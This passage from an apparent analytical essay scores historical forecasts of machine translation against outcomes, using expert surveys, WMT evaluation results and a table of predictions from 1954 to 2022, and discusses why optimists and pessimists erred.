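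In February 2016, just before the method of machine translation changed, *A perfect Babelfish in 2026?* rejected a forecast by someone named Ross, who expected a device called Google Interpreter. Its main objection was that translation software processed language "statistically, and statistically only". The post argued that such programs could not parse grammar or understand human experience, and that they would get nowhere near human translators as long as this remained true.

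Google switched to neural translation within the year, which makes the forecast hard to judge. Neural networks also learn from statistical patterns, and nobody programs them with a grammar, so the post's condition may still hold. In that case, the results of WMT 2025 contradict the forecast. But if the networks have learned something that deserves to be called grammar or comprehension, the condition no longer holds and the forecast was never tested. The post also predicted that machines would have trouble with ordinary speech, which is full of unfinished sentences and filler words. Speech was the hardest kind of text for machines at WMT 2025, though probably in large part because of faulty transcripts.

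Silberman reports that in 1991 Eric Nyberg of Carnegie Mellon University presented his group's knowledge-based approach to visitors from Japan. Their leader thanked him politely, then told the others in Japanese, "This will never work." Nyberg's group went on to build a system for the manuals of Caterpillar, the maker of construction machinery. Caterpillar later estimated that its authors worked two to five times faster with it. The system worked because the authors kept to a vocabulary of 70,000 words and phrases and human editors marked the meaning of ambiguous words, so the visitor wasn't wrong if he meant translation without human help.

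### What researchers said in surveys

Surveys are better evidence than quotations because the organisers choose the questions in advance and publish the answers whether or not they turn out to be right. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks, three of which concerned translation. A different random subset of the 352 respondents answered each task's questions.

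| Task | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as a fluent but unskilled bilingual, for most texts and most popular languages | 42 | 8 years (mid-2024) |
| Translate speech in a new language, learned only from subtitled films and data on other languages | 38 | 10 years (mid-2026) |
| Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using one bilingual document | 35 | 16.6 years (early 2033) |

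Each respondent gave either the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone being reached, or the chance they saw of it being reached within 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. People asked for chances tend to give later dates than people asked for years. In a 2023 survey, when the question was about machines outdoing humans at every task, the forecast was 17 years among people asked for years and 34 among those asked for chances. If the effect was equally strong for translation, a combined median of 8 years could come from a forecast of about 5 years in the first group and about 11 in the second.

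The press made the answers sound bolder. Slator, a trade publication, wrote that machines would "overtake humans" by 2026 at translating speech in a new language learned from subtitled films. The survey question doesn't mention human performance.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, the nine researchers who gave dates for "human-level translation" in 2019 had a median of 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for a 50% chance and 20 years for a 90% chance, so the typical respondent thought it might come in 2024 but could well take until the late 2030s. The middle half of the answers for a 50% chance lay between 6 and 15 years, and one answer of 200 years raised their mean from about 9 years to 31.

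Researchers forecast the 2016 tasks again in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants and around 250 estimates per task. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 shared tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. The paper charts the date for each task but lists only the tasks expected to take more than ten years. None of the three translation tasks is on that list, so respondents gave each at least an even chance by about 2033. The forecast for the newly discovered language is therefore no later than it was in 2016, but the forecasts for the other two could have moved in either direction.

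### Has a machine matched the unskilled bilingual?

The first 2016 task can now be judged, but only indirectly, because WMT's recent evaluations include translations by professionals but not by amateurs. The question lists Czech, Chinese and Arabic as difficult languages. At WMT in 2025, the best machine scored above the professional translation into Czech and Chinese, and slightly below it into Egyptian Arabic. An untrained bilingual should do worse than a professional on average, so if machines are level with professionals or close to it, they have very probably passed the amateurs.

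Two serious objections are that the Czech result came from a single annotator and that the tests left out legal and medical documents, which surely belong among "most types of text". But an amateur would struggle with a contract too, so leaving out such documents may not favour the machine.

It is harder to say when this happened. In 2018 Microsoft's system matched a human translation of Chinese news, possibly by an inexperienced translator, so a machine may have reached the amateur's level that early for one kind of text in one direction. The survey, though, asked when this would be feasible for most texts and most popular languages. Its 2023 round defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory that chose to do it could succeed within a year. That broader milestone seems likely to have become feasible between 2022 and 2025, and the median forecast of mid-2024, with its two-year margin,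 covers nearly all of that range. Someone could test this directly and cheaply by paying untrained bilinguals to translate a few dozen of the WMT documents and having professionals rate the results blind.

The second task was forecast for mid-2026, and the margin allowed around that date has not yet passed. None of the evaluations described so far tested a system that learned a language from subtitled films.

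### The scores

An asterisk marks a forecast whose wording comes from someone else's account of it.

| Forecast | What it claimed | Date set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954 | Electronic translation in important fields of several languages | 1957–59 | Too early |
| University of Michigan scientist, about 1956* | Machine translation a "fait accompli" | "Within a generation", so by the mid-1980s | Not checkable: true of gist, false of professional parity |
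| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No unaided machine will match an average qualified translator | Never | Contradicted for some languages and texts |
| Émile Delavenay, 1960* | The translation machine is "on our doorstep" | None | Not checkable |
| Taube, 1961* | Computers cannot translate properly | Never | Contradicted for some languages, if "properly" means professional parity |
| ALPAC, 1966 | No prospect of useful unedited translation | Near future | About right for general text |
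| Hovy, about 1993 | Multilingual e-mail | About 2003 | About right |
| Hovy, about 1993 | Translating telephones | About 2003 | Too early |
| Business Week, 1998* | A prototype translating telephone | End of 1999 | Not checkable |
| Bastiaens, 1999 | Spoken English heard as Mandarin | 2004 | Too early |
| Kurzweil, 1999* | Spoken translation common | 2019 | About right, if availability counts |
| Clinton, 2000* | Devices that translate at the speed of speech | "Soon" | Not checkable |
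| Smith, 2001 | No high-quality translation of complex writing | Short to medium term | About right |
| DARPA's GALE programme, 2000s | 90 to 95% accuracy from Arabic and Chinese | 2010 | Apparently missed, but a target, not a forecast |
| Kurzweil, about 2011 | Human levels of quality | 2029 | About right for parity in several major languages; open for general quality |
| Dendi, 2015 | A universal translator is very close | None | Not checkable |
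| Ross, 2016* | A "perfect" translating device | 2026 | Not checkable: "perfect" may be his critic's word |
| Ross's critic, 2016 | Purely statistical software will get nowhere near human translators | Never | Contradicted, unless neural networks do more than statistics |
| Survey, 2016 | The level of an unskilled bilingual | Median mid-2024 | About right |
| Survey, 2016 | A new language learned from subtitled films | Median mid-2026 | Open |
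| Survey, 2016 | A newly discovered language from one document | Median early 2033 | Open |
| Hofstadter, 2018 | Good translation of jokes and novels "extremely far away" | None | Not checkable |
| Survey of nine researchers, 2019 | Human-level translation | Median 2029 | Open, or too late if professional parity is enough |
| Translated, 2022 | Editing as fast as checking a perfect translation | About 2028 | Open |

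### Did forecasts miss in both directions?

Of the dated forecasts in the table whose outcome is known, three were too early: Dostert's, Bastiaens's and Hovy's about telephones. DARPA's target would be a fourth if counted as a forecast. None was clearly too late, so the table does not support the common claim that optimists expected machine translation too soon and pessimists too late.

There are only three misses, and if early and late misses were equally likely, all three would fall on the same side one time in four. The forecasts that missed also all set deadlines, which cannot be too late under any scoring rule. Of the settled forecasts with a time limit, only ALPAC's, Smith's and the 2016 survey's could have been too late, and all three were about right.

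The pessimists made a different kind of mistake. Bar-Hillel and Taube ruled out results that were later achieved for some languages and texts. "Never" shouldn't be counted as a very late date, because the two forecasts are corrected differently. A few years of good results can be enough to move a forecast from 2060 to 2040, but a forecaster who said never also has to find out which premise was wrong, and good results alone don't reveal that. A more accurate version of the common claim would be that some optimists set dates that were too early and some pessimists ruled out things that later happened.

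The 2019 survey may be the first clear case of a dated forecast that was too late. If its nine respondents meant professional parity in major languages, machines reached it four or five years before their median date, which is more than the margin of two and a half years. The straight line through the BLEU records up to 2015 was also too pessimistic, but nobody published it as a forecast at the time.

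Some forecasts gave no date. If "on our doorstep" and "soon" mean within five years, Delavenay's and Clinton's bring the number of forecasts that were too early to five. By the same measure, Dendi's "very close" meant by the end of 2020, and whether he was right depends on how universal the translator had to be.

### Which forecasts people remember

A list of famous forecasts is a poor sample of all forecasts. Silberman collected his to show that the future of machine translation "never seem[s] to arrive", so he had no reason to include any that came true. Smith's forecast of "no breakthrough in the next few years" was accurate, but it is less interesting to retell. Suppose that half of 40 forecasts were wrong, and that writers repeat half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. Readers then see ten failures and two successes, and conclude that forecasters are wrong five times out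 of six.

Some remembered failures of machine translation may never have happened. In a famous story, a computer translates "The spirit is willing, but the flesh is weak" into Russian as a remark about good vodka and lousy steak. According to Silberman, Hutchins traced it to a 1962 story in Harper's and found that it was already a familiar joke about translation, including translation by humans.

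Timing also biases the sample. A forecast of professional-quality translation can be shown to be too early as soon as its date passes, but it can't be shown to be too late until machines reach that quality. Every such forecast known to be wrong before the first serious claims of parity in 2018 was therefore too early, even if many people privately expected a much later date.

### Why the forecasts missed

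Defenders of the optimists can argue that critics kept raising the standard. This fits the Michigan forecast, because by the mid-1980s Systran was in regular use and Météo was translating weather bulletins. Machine translation was already a fact, even if readers in 2000 laughed at the prediction. The argument doesn't fit the three forecasts whose dates were too early, because those failed by their own standards.

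Demonstrations explain more of the forecasters' optimism. Dostert had just watched his system translate sentences that he had helped choose. In 2000, Silberman used Janus, a speech translator at Carnegie Mellon, to make travel arrangements with a student playing a German travel agent, and it usually conveyed his meaning. When he ignored the advice to stick to travel, "astrophysics" came out as "Mastercard". Janus had done well partly because it was designed for conversations about trips, rooms and payment. Anyone who saw only the travel conversation would have underestimated the work that remained.

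Speech made this harder to judge because translating it involves two unreliable steps. Robert Frederking, who worked on another Carnegie Mellon system, pointed out to Silberman that speech translation combined speech recognition and translation, neither of which anyone had completely solved. If each step handles 90% of sentences correctly and the errors are independent, the two together handle 81% correctly.

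Kurzweil allowed for the delay between demonstration and widespread use. In an interview with HuffPost, more than two decades after his own company had shown a translating telephone, he said that such technologies have been around for about 20 years by the time they are revolutionary. Adding 20 years to Dostert's 1954 demonstration gives 1974, four years after the Air Force adopted Systran and close to the start of Météo. Adding 20 to the telephone demonstration that Wired lists under 1992 gives 2012, near the start of everyday spoken translation. Two cases picked afterwards don't establish a rule, but adding 20 years would have given both Dostert and Bastiaens more accurate forecasts than their own.

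The best explanation for the pessimists' mistakes is that they assumed the methods of their time would continue. Bar-Hillel imagined people writing an encyclopedia for the machine, and Ross's critic imagined ever larger tables of matching phrases. Both described real limits of the systems they knew. The accurate forecasts depended less on how machines would translate. Respondents to the 2016 survey only had to predict when a machine would reach a certain level, not how it would do so.

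Commercial interest is the most believable explanation, but it is also the hardest to test. Dostert wanted funding and Bastiaens sold translation software, but both had also seen promising demonstrations, so either influence could account for their dates. The best comparison in the table is between Bastiaens and Hovy, a researcher with less commercial interest. They expected translating telephones at almost the same time, around 2003 and 2004, though Hovy was writing about six years earlier, when optimism was easier to excuse. Working for a large company doesn't always lead to a bold date either. Turovsky, speaking for Google in 2019, gave no date.
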